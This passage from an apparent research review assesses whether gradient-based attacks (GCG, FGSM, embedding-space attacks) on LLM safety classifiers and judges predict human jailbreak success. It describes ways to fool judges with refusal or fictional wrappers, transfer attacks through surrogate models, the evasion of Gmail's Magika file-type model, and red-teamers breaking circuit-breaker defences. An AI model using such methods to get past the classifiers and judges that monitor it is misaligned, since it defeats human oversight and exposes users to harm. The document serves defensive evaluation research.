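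Gao then tried to change the judge's "Yes" answers to "No" by adding harmless material around each reply, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The four wrappers were a sentence of refusal, friendly small talk, a claim of educational purpose, and a fictional frame. At least one worked on 3.4% of the harmful replies the judge had caught. A search through a fixed library of wrappers, guided by the judge's probabilities, changed the answer in 1 of 15 cases (6.7%).

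GCG did far better. Gao used the judge's gradients to choose a 20-token suffix for each of 30 replies that the judge had classified as harmful with high confidence. The suffixes changed 21 of the 30 answers to "No", a success rate of 70% (95% interval 54% to 86%). Gao treats this rate as a lower bound because the attack ran for only 50 steps with 32 candidates per step. However, the success rate had levelled off by the end, and the judge's probability of harm was still at least 0.93 in the nine remaining cases, so it is unclear whether a longer search would have changed more answers.

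The samples are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 15 is about 0.2% to 32%. But the two attacks differ in more than their use of gradients. GCG could pick any 20 tokens, while the wrapper search used a fixed list, and nobody wrote new wrappers after seeing which ones failed. The 6.7% therefore measures resistance to ready-made wrappers, and a persistent person might succeed more often.

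Gao also tried the wrappers on three general chat models prompted to act as judges. At least one wrapper fooled them on 57%, 83% and 100% of the harmful replies they had caught, although the last figure comes from only 16 replies. Gao didn't run GCG on these models. A researcher who knew only the 70% figure might replace the HarmBench judge with a chat model that one sentence of refusal can often fool.

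The HarmBench judge scores finished replies for researchers and doesn't block requests. Fooling it lowers the reported attack success rate, which would help someone who wants a defence to look good. If a company used the same model as an output filter, an attacker would have to get the chat model to write the suffix, the same obstacle as with Llama Guard 3 Vision.

### Attacks built on a different model

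Someone without the judge's weights could not have computed Gao's suffixes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for such an attacker. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the real system and adapts to its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on a surrogate, a different model that stands in for the target, and hopes it also fools the target.

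Transfer depends on how well the two models' gradients agree. The three-input classifier from earlier had weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an offset of −1, and FGSM fooled it at ε = 0.5. Suppose that an attacker can't see those weights and trains one of two surrogates:

| Surrogate's weights | Offset | Surrogate's score before attack | Surrogate's score after FGSM | Target's score after the same change |
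| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1, 1) | −1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1, 1) | −2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The first surrogate's weights have the wrong sizes but the right signs, so FGSM makes the same change as it would on the target, and the attack transfers. The second surrogate has the wrong sign on one weight, so FGSM lowers the second input number instead of raising it, and the target still labels the result harmful. The attacker would need a budget above 1 to fool the target this way, compared with 0.43 using the target's own gradient. Both surrogates labelled the original input correctly and FGSM fooled both, so the attacker can't tell from those results which attack will transfer.

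Text attacks have the same problem, with many more numbers involved. Gao does not establish whether the suffixes would work on another judge or after paraphrasing, so the 70% figure applies only to attackers who have this judge's weights.

### Filters for odd strings

The perplexity filter that Chi and colleagues suggested relies on GCG suffixes being unusual text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a language model is choosing among at each position. Suppose a 40-token English request has a perplexity of 30 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. Together they have a perplexity of about 208, so a filter with a threshold of 100 would catch them. If the same suffix followed 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, the total would rise only from 30 to about 34, and the filter would have to score short stretches separately to catch the suffix.

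Adding a perplexity filter could greatly lower a system's GCG success rate while hardly affecting jailbreaks that people write in fluent English, which already consist of likely tokens. An attacker who knows about the filter can make GCG's search favour likelier tokens, but this leaves fewer suffixes to choose from.

### The prompt must also get a useful answer

Passing the classifier achieves nothing if the model then refuses or writes nonsense. Gao notes earlier work which found that many apparent jailbreaks are "empty", meaning that the model doesn't refuse but provides little real content. If C means that the prompt passes the classifier and M means that the model gives a useful harmful answer, then

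P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M | C)

The second factor is the chance of a useful answer among prompts that pass. A GCG test on the classifier alone measures only the first factor. Here are two imaginary attacks, with M measured while the classifier is switched off:

| Attack | Passes the classifier | Gets a useful answer | Both, if independent | Possible range for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised suffix | 70% | 10% | 7% | 0% to 10% |
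| Human-written | 30% | 40% | 12% | 0% to 30% |

The suffix evades the classifier more than twice as often as the human-written prompts do, but if the two events are independent, the human-written prompts succeed more often against the whole system. The range in the last column covers every possible relation between the two events. It runs from the sum of their probabilities minus 1, or zero if that is negative, to the smaller of the two probabilities.

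It is rarely safe to assume that passing the classifier and getting a useful answer from the model are independent. A fictional story may hide the purpose of a request from both the classifier and the model. If the model usefully answers 80% of the human-written prompts that pass, the joint rate is 24%, twice the independent estimate. A suffix may instead confuse both the classifier and the model. If only 2% of the suffix prompts that pass get a useful answer, the joint rate is 1.4%. An attacker with the weights of both models could search for one suffix that passes the classifier and still gets a useful answer, which might push the joint rate above the independent estimate. A tester therefore has to measure joint success on the complete system, because multiplying two separately measured rates can give an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

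Attackers can also try again, unless the system stops them. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that even attackers who knew every component and the model's parameters seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They suggest that a system stop passing a user's inputs to the model after several look suspicious.

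This kind of limit can change which attack is more dangerous. Suppose the system closes an account at the third blocked prompt and attempts are independent. The suffix attacker succeeds on 7% of attempts and the classifier blocks 30%, so the attacker has about a 47% chance of succeeding before losing the account. The person succeeds on 12% of attempts, but the classifier blocks 70%, so the chance is about 38%. How often an attack passes the classifier can therefore matter even when few of the passing prompts get a useful answer.

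### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

People outside a laboratory may rarely run white-box attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tricks against machine-learning systems, which helps explain why companies give gradient-based attacks low priority. Some of the researchers worked at Meta and Norton. The paper's evidence comes from spam and phishing, not from chat models.

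In one case study, researchers examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Those pages used simple tactics. Twenty-five altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 used cropping, and some combined several tactics. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

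This is decent evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient-based attacks are absent. The review covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed an attack that made the detector label a phishing page as safe with high confidence. The detector was also closed to outsiders, so they had no direct way to compute its gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how a page was made without asking the attacker. On a 2023 poster for the paper, they say that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet.

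Another case study describes Facebook's spam defences, which check for automation, illegitimate account access and abnormal behaviour before a content classifier makes the last check. A spammer has to pass all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. That makes a query attack much harder than in a laboratory, where the attacker sees the output of a single model directly. A safety classifier on a chat service may be easier to probe if the service has fewer layers or lets people open new accounts freely.

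Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors. The teams could see the detectors' scores but not their weights. Four teams got every page past every detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, first planned to train copies of the detectors, but dropped the idea because copying takes many queries and the contest rewarded teams for using few. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead and finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, needed more queries but only 12 days, so query counts are a poor measure of human effort.

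The economic argument is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a discussion quoted in the paper that the optimisation is not the expensive part. Attackers have to build a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, because a single suffix copied by thousands of people would be easy to block. But the cost of doing this could fall quickly if someone publishes a good tool, so we can't tell from evidence from 2022 what attackers will do later.

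*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Surrogates, public weights and informed attackers

An attacker without the target's gradients may still be able to use gradients from a surrogate model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that attacks on an approximation of a refusal-trained model's internal safety classifier often transferred to the full model, but the researchers needed the model's weights to build the approximation. An attacker without those weights would have to train a surrogate on the system's answers or start from a similar public model.

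Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Researchers often assumed that attackers had more access, including more queries, than outsiders had in practice. But for each of the six kinds of attack in the survey, including evasion, some respondents' systems met the conditions for the attack. An argument that holds for typical attackers may therefore be wrong for a particular company.

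Some companies use a model that anyone can download. According to Nasr and colleagues, Gmail's malware filter used a public model called Magika, with the same weights, to identify file types and send each file to a suitable scanner. They adapted GCG to change bytes inside a file, and fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. A file sent to the wrong scanner was more likely to get through.

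The 90% rate applies to Magika alone, but the researchers also got some malware samples past all of Gmail's defences. They had Google's permission and sent the files only to themselves, so the study shows that the attack was practical, not that criminals had used it. They then helped Google deploy a new version that relies on keeping some information secret. Against that version, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

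Llama Guard and the HarmBench judge have public weights. If a company uses either one unchanged, attackers can compute its gradients, and if the company fine-tunes one, the public version is a promising surrogate for the fine-tuned one. Attackers can also get private weights through leaks or theft.

Security engineers generally assume that an attacker knows how a system works, because secrecy may fail without anyone noticing. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this assumption for research, but argue that companies with limited budgets may sensibly deal with common attacks first and may benefit from a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers. Evtimov and colleagues also judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples, but found the unsophisticated attacks just as hard to defend against.

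### Choosing between the pessimistic figure and a forecast

The choice depends on how often attacks occur and what one success would cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that makes more everyday mistakes. Suppose that the ordinary model has accuracy A and fails on every attack, while the robust model has accuracy A − z on attacks and normal inputs alike. If a fraction p of inputs are attacks, and errors cost cₐ on attacks and cₙ on normal inputs, the two models are equally costly when

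p · cₐ · (A − z) = (1 − p) · cₙ · z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs cost. If all errors cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models, and counting training costs strengthens their case.

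But if an error on an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even loss rises to about 48 points. The equation is too simple for a safety classifier, because missing a harmful prompt and blocking a harmless one do different amounts of harm. It still shows why a filter for rude language and a filter for weapons instructions may need different tests, even if they receive the same number of attacks.

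The white-box figure is the right one for deciding whether to publish a classifier's weights, or whether a classifier with public weights can be the main barrier to answers that could cause grave harm. It also matters for a judge used to train another model, since that model can learn to exploit the judge's errors during training, without any human attacker.

A developer needs a forecast to set a blocking threshold for a consumer service, hire enough people to review flagged conversations or estimate next month's misuse. A buyer needs one to choose between two closed classifiers for ordinary use. Gao's 70% would be a poor basis for any of these decisions, because it comes from attacks that use gradients and measures only the change in one label. Useful evidence would combine the results of attacks by people with ordinary access to the complete system with an estimate of how often such people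 try.

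## How well embedding-space attacks predict other attacks

Human testing is slow and expensive, so an automatic score that predicted its results would be useful even if no real attacker could run the attack behind it. Beyer and colleagues looked for such a score in *FAST PROXIES FOR LLM ROBUSTNESS EVALUATION*. Their embedding-space attack ran hundreds of times faster than the six text attacks whose success they wanted to predict. The targets were refusal-trained chat models, and only one of the six text attacks used human-written prompts.

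### Six attacks and three proxies

The study covered 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. Twenty-four of the models are published ones, and the rest are versions of Llama 3 8B that Beyer and colleagues stopped at different points in safety training. For every request, the six attacks produced 727 prompts:

| Attack | How it makes prompts | Prompts per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Gradient-guided search for a suffix | 250 |
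| AmpleGCG | A language model trained to write suffixes like GCG's | 200 |
| Human templates | A fixed list of jailbreaks that people wrote | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search that starts from human templates | 100 |
| BEAST | Suffix search without gradients | 40 |
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites the request | 25 |

A request counted as broken if any of the 727 prompts worked. The experiment involved about 7.2 million attempts, equivalent to roughly 4,800 hours on one GPU at the average speed.

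Beyer and colleagues limited false successes over so many attempts by counting a reply as harmful only if both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 8B judged it harmful. If each judge independently erred on 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success in 727 attempts would be about 7%, compared with near certainty for a single judge. The two probably share some errors, so the real chance is likely to be higher.

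The researchers compared the combined success rate with three proxies that need little compute: an embedding-space attack, prefilling, and direct prompting. The embedding-space attack is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). Prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply, typically an agreement to help, and lets the model continue. Direct prompting sends the harmful request with no attack. These last two take about a second per request.

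### Which proxy earned which coefficient

The paper reports three correlation coefficients. Pearson's measures how closely two success rates follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that the two success rates put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Models compared | Direct prompting | Embedding-space attack and prefilling |
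| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from six families | Spearman 0.94, Kendall 0.83, low Pearson | Spearman 0.90 and 0.79, Kendall 0.73 and 0.61 |
| Variants of Llama 3 8B | Pearson 0.62, Spearman and Kendall at least as high as the others' | Pearson above 0.62 for both |
| Llama 3 8B at different stages of safety training | Higher Spearman and Kendall than the others | Roughly linear relation for both |

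The paper's text doesn't identify which pair in the first row belongs to the embedding-space attack. It is probably the higher pair, because the conclusion describes prefilling as generally inferior to the other two attacks. Either way, the highest rank coefficients belong to direct prompting, which uses no gradients. The abstract reports a Pearson coefficient of 0.87 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.94 for direct prompting and embedding-space attacks together, so a reader could easily mistake 0.94 for the embedding-space attack's result. The 0.87 presumably comes from the embedding-space attack, since a straight line fitted the direct prompting results poorly across families. In the workshop version, Beyer and colleagues report 0.86 and 0.97 instead.

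A buyer can convert Kendall's coefficient into the share of model pairs that a proxy orders correctly. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.83 means that direct prompting orders about 92% of pairs correctly. The other two proxies order about 87% and 81% correctly.

Direct prompting can rank models well and still fit a line badly because it succeeds on less than 5% of requests for all but the weakest models. Suppose five models answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 40% of plain harmful requests, and the six attacks together succeed on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so the Spearman coefficient is 1, but the Pearson coefficient is only 0.76. A developer who measured 1% with direct prompting would have no simple way to estimate that the six attacks succeed on 40%.

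The embedding-space attack's success rates spread over a wider range than direct prompting's, and its Pearson coefficient was higher at every number of requests that Beyer and colleagues tried. This is some evidence that the attack can predict how often other attacks succeed against a model, as well as how models rank. But Beyer and colleagues report only how well the points fit a line. They don't report the prediction error for a model left out of the fit, which is the error a developer would face with a new model.

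### When direct prompting stops working

The embedding-space attack also ranked models better than direct prompting did when the test used fewer than 50 requests. A model that answers 2% of plain harmful requests has about a 67% chance of answering none in a sample of 20, so several fairly different models would tie at zero. With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 0.2%. But if the model answered only 0.1% of such requests, it would still have about a 75% chance of answering none of the 300. Beyer and colleagues expect direct prompting to need more requests as models improve.

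*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open chat models on 50 plain harmful requests, and none of the models complied with any. LAA, an attack that uses the token probabilities a model returns, then succeeded on between 2% and 98% of the same requests, depending on the model. Direct prompting did not reveal these differences. An embedding-space attack might have, but the study did not include one.

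### What the correlations cover

The result supports the claim that embedding-space attacks predict how small open chat models rank in robustness to an automated set of attacks. Beyer and colleagues describe the models as having fewer than 10 billion parameters, though the list includes Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They say the result needs to be checked on models of other sizes and with other attacks.

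The criterion also resembles the proxy, because GCG and AmpleGCG supply 450 of the 727 prompts (62%), and GCG pushes the model toward an agreeing first phrase, as embedding-space attacks usually do. A model that strongly resists such phrases would look robust on both measures, whether or not it resisted human-written jailbreaks. The same two judges scored the proxies and the criterion, so a model whose style confused a judge would get a misleading score on both.

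The human-written attacks are 112 templates that nobody revised after seeing a refusal. The published coefficients are for all six attacks together, so they don't show how well the embedding-space attack predicts the templates alone. Of the 24 published models, six derive from Mistral 7B and four from Llama 3 8B, so there are fewer than 24 independent cases.

Beyer and colleagues tested no separate safety classifier and used Llama Guard 3 only as a judge. Two arXiv searches for work on proxy metrics turned up no study that correlates FGSM, PGD or DeepFool scores of text safety classifiers with the results of human attacks, but the search was narrow and such a study may exist. The nearest evidence is still Bassani and Sanchez's comparison of 15 classifiers, where the miss rate on plain requests also predicted results on human wording better than a gradient-based attack did.

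### A criterion that moves

No test can predict a criterion better than the criterion agrees with itself, and attack success rates change with details that few people would count as part of a model's robustness. Park and colleagues built jailbreak prompts for their seven models in the default setting. They then sent the identical prompts again after adding a system prompt that described a personality and did not mention safety. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of five personalities raised the success rate. These are the rates for LAA under the default and two of the personalities:

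| Model | Default | Conscientious | Extravert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 58% | 16% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 86% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 96% |

By default, the smaller Llama 2 looks more robust than the larger one, with one successful attack in 50 against seven, but that gap could be chance. The conscientious personality reverses the order, with 29 successes on the smaller model and seven on the larger, a gap too large to be chance. Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Attacks on one model succeeded 14% of the time by default. Telling that model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

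The seven models keep roughly the same order under each personality. The Spearman correlation between their default rates and their rates under each personality is between 0.92 and 0.96, because two of the models are far more robust than the other five by default. A validation study with such a wide spread of models could report a high correlation and still be useless to someone choosing between two similar ones. It would also be a poor guide to the models' actual rates, whether or not the models were similar.

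A classifier that reads only the user's prompt gives the same label whatever the system prompt is. But the model it protects may respond differently under different system prompts, so the success rate of attacks on the whole system can still change.

An attack may also have a low success rate because the model is too weak to follow the jailbreak. Hong and colleagues compared how often 11 chat models gave harmful answers to plain requests and to versions of the same requests transformed by 16 attacks. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but to an average of 24.8% of the transformed ones. The model sometimes could not decode a request that an attack had reversed or turned into code. The attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one on 20.3% of requests to the five models that the researchers ran with full access to the weights, compared with 4.2% for the six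 that they used only through an API.

The published rates weaken the case for using direct prompting as a predictor. The Spearman correlation between success on plain requests and average success under the 16 attacks is 0.89 for the six models used through an API and −0.3 for the other five. Those five were also tested with four attacks that need access to a model's internals, including GCG. Average success under those four attacks has a Spearman correlation of −0.1 with average success under the other 16. Five models are far too few to conclude anything from either negative correlation. Hong and colleagues had chosen half of the 100 requests because models often answered them without any attack.

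Operational limits can have the same effect as a weak model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, reports an attack success rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but warns that a spending limit cut those runs short.

Judges also make results unstable. Hong and colleagues had HarmBench's judge score the same saved replies twice. It labelled 3% to 18% of them harmful when given the original harmful request and 83% to 94% when given the full jailbreak prompt. *Know Thy Judge* reports that small changes, such as to a reply's style, can shift a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, argue that researchers usually validate judges without accounting for how much replies vary between target models and between attacks. In a correlation study, judge error would differ between systems, so averaging over more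 requests wouldn't remove it.

Conversation length also matters. In *Proprietary Problems*, the security company Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two settings. In the longer conversations, attack success rates rose by more than 54 percentage points for two models and fell for three Amazon models. Cisco sells AI security products, so an independent replication would be welcome, but a study that measured resistance only to single-message attacks could validate a test for the wrong kind of attack.

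Researchers also can't safely borrow criterion scores from earlier papers. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild 30 published attacks and run them under settings matched to the original papers. The resulting success rates differed from the published ones by anywhere from −16 to +20 percentage points, and the average size of the difference was 5.7 points. The positive and negative differences mostly cancelled, so the overall average was only 0.26 points. Some of the differences may come from the agents' code, since eight of the attacks had no official implementation to copy.

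Psychologists have a formula for how such noise affects a correlation. If R is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same thing, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R of the test × R of the criterion)

If the reliability R is 0.8 for the gradient-based score and 0.5 for the human results, a true correlation of 0.9 would be measured as about 0.57. A modest correlation might therefore mean that the gradient-based score is a poor predictor or that the human results are noisy. To find out which, a researcher can split the human testers into two groups that attack the same classifiers separately, then correlate the groups' results.

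### How many classifiers a validation study needs

The sample size for a correlation across classifiers is the number of classifiers. Testing eight classifiers on ten thousand prompts each would make each score more precise, but the sample size would still be eight.

The usual way to compute an interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent classifiers. For r = 0.6, z is 0.693. With eight classifiers the standard error is 0.447, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.18 to 1.57. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.18 and 0.92. The same calculation for larger samples gives:

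| Classifiers | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

If the observed correlation is 0.6, a study needs at least 11 classifiers to exclude a correlation of zero, so eight are too few to show that the test has any predictive value. To have an 80% chance of excluding zero when the true correlation is 0.6, a study would need about 20. These numbers assume that the classifiers are independent, and ten fine-tuned copies of Llama Guard would provide much less evidence than ten independent classifiers. The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations.

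A gradient-based test should also add something to the free information in the miss rate on plain requests. The partial correlation measures this. If g is the gradient-based score, h the human success rate and b the miss rate without any attack, it is

(r_gh − r_gb · r_hb) / √((1 − r_gb²)(1 − r_hb²))

Suppose the gradient-based score correlates at 0.6 with human success and 0.7 with the plain miss rate, and the plain miss rate correlates at 0.8 with human success. The partial correlation between the gradient-based score and human success, controlling for the plain miss rate, is then about 0.09. Nearly all of the test's apparent predictive power would then come from information the developer could have gotten by sending the plain requests.

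### How to run the comparison

All the classifiers need the same false-alarm rate. If a researcher set one classifier at five thresholds and treated the results as five classifiers, the miss rates for gradient-based and human-written attacks would rank the five in the same order, because raising the score needed to block a prompt lets more of both through. That agreement would come from the thresholds, not from differences in robustness. To avoid a milder version of this problem when comparing different classifiers, a researcher would set each threshold so that the classifier flags the same small share of the same harmless conversations.

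Setting the thresholds takes a lot of harmless text. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless conversations produce about ten false alarms, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the interval narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

The study should also test every classifier with the same protected model, set of system prompts, list of harmful requests and judging procedure, with people checking the apparent successes. If one classifier guards a strong model and another guards a weak one, the second may get credit for stopping jailbreaks that failed only because the weak model didn't understand them. Comparing results across the system prompts in the set would show whether the classifiers' ranking depends on the prompt.

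A study must include some attack families that the classifiers were not trained on. R2D2, the chat model trained on GCG suffixes, resisted GCG completely but not human templates. A study that included such a model would partly measure what its developers had trained it on. Where the training data are secret, the researcher can at least use attacks that appeared after the classifier's release. A researcher who uses a formula to combine several test scores into one forecast should fit it on some classifiers and some kinds of human attack, then check it on others.

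The researcher should write down the forecast before the human attacks begin. A tester can choose among FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and GCG, and then among budgets, step counts and suffix lengths, which easily gives 20 versions of the score. With eight classifiers, a score unrelated to human success has about a 6% chance of correlating with it at 0.6 or more. Among 20 such scores, if independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.6 is about 70%. Real versions overlap, so the risk is lower, but anyone who picks the best version afterwards will overstate its value. The forecast should give expected success rates as well as a ranking, so that the study can report the average error in percentage points along with the correlation.

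The human testers should not know the gradient-based scores, because they might try harder against a classifier that looks weak. They should also spend equal time on each classifier and test the classifiers in random order, since they will get better with practice.

Human testing takes a long time when classifiers are strong. The testers who attacked Anthropic's production system found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. Spending that long on each of 30 classifiers would take 51,000 hours, and finding one vulnerability in one classifier and two in another would not show which was better. A researcher could use a looser definition of success, such as any harmful prompt that the classifier passes, but this would be a less direct measure of the harm that the classifier is meant to prevent. Replaying an archive of old human jailbreaks against 30 classifiers would take very little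 time. However, some of the classifiers may have been trained on the archive, and the people who wrote the jailbreaks were attacking other systems.

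## What happened when people attacked the same defences

No published study seems to meet all these conditions for safety classifiers, but several research groups have had people and algorithms attack the same defended systems. Most of those systems were chat models or prompt-injection detectors, but the results still show how much the outcomes of human and algorithmic attacks can differ, and some of the reasons why.

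### Professional red-teamers against defended chat models

Li and colleagues published 537 conversations from an experiment that tested human and automated attacks using the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks targeted four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET use circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. LAT uses adversarial training on the model's internal activations, and DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through a reply as well as at the start.

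A red-teamer had at most 30 minutes to get a full answer to a request. If the answer was only partial, a second person started from scratch, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Red-teamers could choose among three settings in the chat window for how random the replies were.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings. GCG and AutoPrompt, an older attack of the same kind, used the models' gradients. The other four, including PAIR, used only the models' outputs. In the ensemble rate below, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks worked on it.

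| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Ensemble of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |

People beat the ensemble by 19.6 points on DERTA, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT.

GCG showed that all three models had flaws, and its success rate was highest on DERTA, which was also the weakest against people. But it succeeded on seven requests against both RR and LAT, while people's success rate was 24 points higher on LAT than on RR. People's success rate was 18 times GCG's on RR, 26 times on LAT and 2.5 times on DERTA, so no single conversion factor would make GCG's rate an accurate forecast of people's. The ensemble's success rates ranked the three models in the same order as people's did, which would happen by chance one time in six.

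### What else differed between the people and the algorithms

About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message, while every automated attack had to work in one. If that share held for each model, people succeeded with a single message on about 4% of requests to RR, 6% to LAT and 7% to DERTA, which is less often than the ensemble did. These figures understate what people could do in one message, because they had no reason to limit themselves to one. Still, we can't tell from this experiment how much of people's success came from ingenuity and how much from being able to hold a conversation.

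People also had a time limit, while the automated attacks stopped after a set amount of computation. Successful human attacks took an average of between 12.6 minutes (against DERTA) and 17.3 minutes (against LAT), depending on the defence. Li and colleagues say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more, and that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

Grading also differed, which probably lowered the human success rates. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened first and a person then checked everything it had flagged. For the human jailbreaks, reviewers judged first and GPT-4o then rejected 6% to 12% of the ones they had approved. Without those rejections, the human success rate on RR would have been about 58%.

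The defences included no separate safety classifier or perplexity filter. The closest equivalent was CYGNET's circuit breaker, which ends the conversation on the public website once it detects harmful content. Several red-teamers complained that the defended models also refused harmless questions or answered them with gibberish, and the success rates don't adjust for this.

A smaller test gave a similar result on a different kind of defence, RMU, which is a training method meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. People recovered the knowledge on 11 more of the 43 questions than the ensemble did, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. The people could spend as long as they liked on each question, within a total of 240 hours, so the comparison is looser than the main one.

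### The apparent reversal between CYGNET and RR

People broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for the automated attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people. Li and colleagues cite this result when they warn against treating automated success rates as a proxy for human ones.

The evidence for the automated half of the reversal is weak. CYGNET's weights are private, and Li and colleagues did not run their automated attacks on it. They took the zero success rates from the developers' paper, whose tests may have used a different system prompt, and they advise against comparing these figures directly with the human ones. On RR, the same three attacks succeeded on 7, 1 and 13 of the 240 requests. The automated ranking depends on a gap of at most 13 requests, or 5.4 percentage points,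 between experiments in two laboratories. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks, the success rates they measured differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average.

The human half of the comparison is stronger, because people broke CYGNET on 169 requests and RR on 124, a gap too large to put down to chance. But the group of red-teamers changed from one model to the next, and they learned as they went. One of them mentions a trick discovered on LAT that had not come to mind during the earlier work on CYGNET. Their comments also suggest that they attacked RR before CYGNET, so practice may have raised the CYGNET figure.

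The reversal is therefore plausible but unproven. The difference in level is much harder to dismiss, because a developer who relied on the results of zero would have been wrong by 70 points.

CYGNET's developers had also tried an embedding-space attack, which succeeded on 7.9% of requests. Li and colleagues exclude it from their comparison because it edits the model's internals. The attack correctly showed that CYGNET could still produce harmful answers, even though the text attacks had elicited none, but its success rate did not indicate how easily people would obtain them.

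### Twelve defences and attacks fitted to each

The automated attacks may have done poorly largely because they were run with default settings. Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025 that researchers usually test defences with old prompts or with generic algorithms given little computing time. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and tailored an attack to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

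One of the 12 defences was Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR. The attacker was a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, that proposed prompts and received the replies and a score. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests in the test. Automated attacks can evidently do better than the earlier 8.3% for six of them on RR, and better than the 51.7% for people, although the two studies may have used different base models.

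Knowing how a defence works also helped attackers. MELON runs an AI agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. An automated search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when given no information about its method, and in 95% when given a description of it.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, for much the same reasons that PGD is hard to adapt from images to text. They recommend methods that generate text directly.

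Yet GCG, the only gradient-based attack in their study, worked. They ran it against RPO, a defence that adds a protective passage to the prompt, and it succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 98% for the reinforcement-learning attack. A developer who had tested RPO with GCG would have correctly concluded that RPO was vulnerable.

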